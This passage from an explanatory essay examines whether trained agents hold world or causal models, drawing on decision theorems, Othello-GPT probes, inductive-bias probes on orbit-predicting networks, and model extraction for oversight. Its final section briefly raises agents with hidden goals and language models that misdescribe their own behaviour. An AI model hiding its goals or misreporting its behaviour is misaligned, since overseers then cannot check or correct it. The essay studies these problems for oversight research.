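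Wentworth's own repair adds a penalty for using memory. Suppose an agent looks at the sky in the evening and writes itself a note. In the morning, with only the note to go on, it has to choose between a bet on rain and a lottery with a known chance t of winning the same prize. If t is always 0.5, the note only has to record whether rain is more likely than not. If t can take any value, the agent needs different notes for rain probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, because the best choice differs when t is 0.65. If the agent stores as little as possible, two skies that both give a probability of 0.7 must lead to the same note. The note therefore corresponds exactly to the probability of rain given the evening sky.

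Wentworth proves the general version for an agent that receives information in two rounds, the second of which determines its decision problem. If the range of possible problems is rich enough, the smallest memory that allows optimal decisions corresponds exactly to the probability distribution of the system's state given the first round's information. Varying the decision problem plays the same role here as varying the lottery in Nayebi's method. But Wentworth also requires the memory to be as small as possible, so the result describes what the agent stores rather than what an outsider could calculate.

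The repaired theorem does not specify the encoding, which could be one that nobody else can read. It also assumes perfect decisions and no wasted memory, and trained networks meet neither condition. Finally, a distribution over the system's state is not a full causal model, because it does not describe how that state would respond to interventions.

### Recovering beliefs instead of facts

Representation theorems come closer to describing the agent's own point of view. Savage proved the best-known one, which shows that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a unique set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique apart from its scale. As in Halpern and Piermont's causal version, the axioms require only consistency, so the beliefs inferred from the person's choices may be false. For instance, if the guessing agent switches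 at q = 5/6 instead of 5/7, its choices may reveal a consistent but false belief that P(Y=0 | X=0) is 0.6.

Richens and colleagues point out that a theorem that lets us attribute probabilities and utilities to an agent doesn't show that the agent has learned anything about its environment. We could attribute them even to an agent that acts purely at random.

If an agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model of the environment, Richens and colleagues' algorithm can also recover that model, even if it is inaccurate. This assumes less about the agent than Savage's axioms, which require it to rank all its options. But it does assume that the agent has a model, so the result cannot be evidence that it has one.

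### Looking inside a network

Evidence about what an agent holds must come from its internal workings or from how it learns something new. Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues presented in 2022, is an early and influential example of studying internal workings. In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an 8 × 8 board. Li and colleagues trained a GPT model to predict legal next moves from the list of moves so far, without showing it the board.

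Richens and Everitt describe two findings about this network. Its activations contained a linear representation of the board, so weighted sums of the activations were enough to reconstruct the position. When researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for boards outside the training distribution. Richens and Everitt compare this to the way a causal model supports predictions about interventions.

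The second finding is the stronger evidence, because altering a representation and watching the behaviour change shows that the network uses it. Researchers usually find representations by training a probe, a small model that predicts some fact about the world from a network's activations. Richens and colleagues warn that this can leave it unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, in the probe or in both. In Yamin and colleagues' ForkWorld experiment, for example, the agents given a domain label also received their position as input, so the probe that predicted their next position could have learned the rules of movement by itself.

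Richens and colleagues also see a risk of circularity in such tests, because assuming that an agent responds correctly to every change in its representation is close to assuming that it has a causal model. Measuring the responses instead reduces this risk, but the conclusion then covers only the changes tested. The Othello result is also narrower than the theorems, because representing the current board does not amount to modelling how moves change it.

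Finding a causal model in a network does not imply low regret. Someone who knows the rules of chess has an exact model of how the pieces move and may still lose every game. An accurate causal model is enough to identify good policies, but the agent still has to compute them. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may learn a good model and still violate their regret bound because it plans badly. A method that examines only the policy may then miss a model that a probe might find.

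### Inductive-bias probes

The second approach is to teach a network something new and see how it generalises. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reason that a network that has learned a world model should extrapolate from a few examples in ways that fit that model. They call their test an inductive-bias probe. It has three steps:

1. Create many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state of the world, such as the position on an Othello board.
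2. Train a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
3. Compare the copies' answers to new inputs. Inputs that lead to the same state should get the same answer, and inputs that lead to different states should often get different answers.

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' next positions with a squared error about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline in which the planets stayed still. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

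On a larger set of simulated systems, Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions of the force's strength. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, and three of the formulas did not include distance at all. When they repeated the search with a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law all five times.

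The table shows results for five kinds of network trained on Othello. In the last two columns, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

| Network | Top predictions that are legal moves | Same answer for the same board | Different answers for different boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 99.2% | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 99.6% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
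| Mamba | 99.9% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 99.9% | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The networks tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same legal moves. This fits Nayebi's conclusion that the only distinctions a set of tasks forces an agent to make are the ones those tasks test. Two boards with the same legal moves may allow different moves later in the game, but a transformer can reread all the moves played so far at every turn, so it does not have to track the full board.

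However, the probe's scores do not simply measure useful knowledge. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 in the last two columns, higher than the trained one, but the trained transformer was much better at learning to judge which player had more tiles (95.6 per cent accuracy compared with 75.4). Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores generally transfer better, but the correlations range from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task and the measure.

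None of this contradicts the theorems, which imply a causal model only for agents that do well across a large family of shifts or goals. The orbit network was excellent on one distribution and one task. Its failure to predict forces fits the theorems' contrapositive, that an agent without the relevant information must have high regret somewhere in the family. This failure does not directly test the theorems, because Vafa and colleagues retrained the network for each new task, while the theorems concern agents that adapt without retraining.

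Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at 10 of those times, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so a model could know Newton's law and still fail to recognise that it applied. Much more capable models have since replaced all three, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

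### Kepler's model and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit network's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins without giving the network any information about which bins were adjacent. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network received.

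In a network given 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but the gravitational force less well (about 0.9). In a network given only two, they recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian, because it appears to fit a curve to the orbit, and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network made more accurate predictions.

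In these simulations, the force depends only on the planet's position, and two successive positions are almost always enough to determine the whole ellipse. Both networks therefore had the information to calculate both sets of quantities, but each held a different set in a form that was easy to read.

The form of a network's model could matter after a shift. Suppose a planet is moving in a circle around the sun and a forward push raises its speed by 10 per cent, so that its new orbit reaches about 1.53 times its old distance from the sun. A network that works out the force from the last two positions could predict the new orbit once it had two positions from after the push. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix two orbits, so it should have high regret until the old positions dropped out. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a mechanistic model can generalise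 far beyond its training data.

An explicit causal graph may add little if the data are good enough. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) trained 1,240 models to predict environments containing several agents, using data from expert agents that sometimes acted at random. Models with more accurate causal graphs made better predictions, but this association disappeared after controlling for the amount of randomness, and a model with no graph did equally well on the same data. The graph did help when agents could see only part of the environment or when its layout changed, but a corrupted graph was worse than none. The causal information in the data mattered more than whether the model represented it as a graph, as the identifiability constraint would suggest.

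### Extracting models for oversight

Richens and Everitt hope that extraction could narrow the gap between what AI systems can do and what people understand. They cite a finding that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures accurately, had not improved understanding of how proteins fold. They argue that if a controller is robust enough, one can always extract an interpretable causal model of the system it controls. Richens and colleagues see a use for extraction in AI safety, because many proposals for checking an agent's plans require an accurate model of the environment, which overseers may lack. Extraction needs only the agent's policy, so it could work even if a developer kept the network's weights private. More capable agents would yield more accurate models.

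Scale is the most obvious obstacle. Richens and colleagues demonstrated extraction in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which has 2,000 transition probabilities. At about 50 questions per probability, that is 100,000 in total. An environment with 1,000 states and 5 actions would need 250 million, and most real environments are far larger.

Getting reliable answers is also difficult. A language model asked what it would do after some shift may describe its behaviour wrongly. Overseers could instead put the agent in the shifted environment and watch, but building or simulating that environment may require much of the knowledge they hoped to extract. They must also choose which variables to ask about, so they could miss anything they have no concept of.

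The theorems also assume that the agent's goal is known, but overseers may suspect that an agent has a hidden goal. In the guessing task, a mistake about the payoffs turned a probability of 0.7 into 0.47. Overseers who do not understand an environment also cannot easily check that the agent's regret there is low. Without that check, the extracted model may describe only the agent's false beliefs. It could still help overseers predict what the agent will do next, as long as the agent acts consistently on those beliefs.
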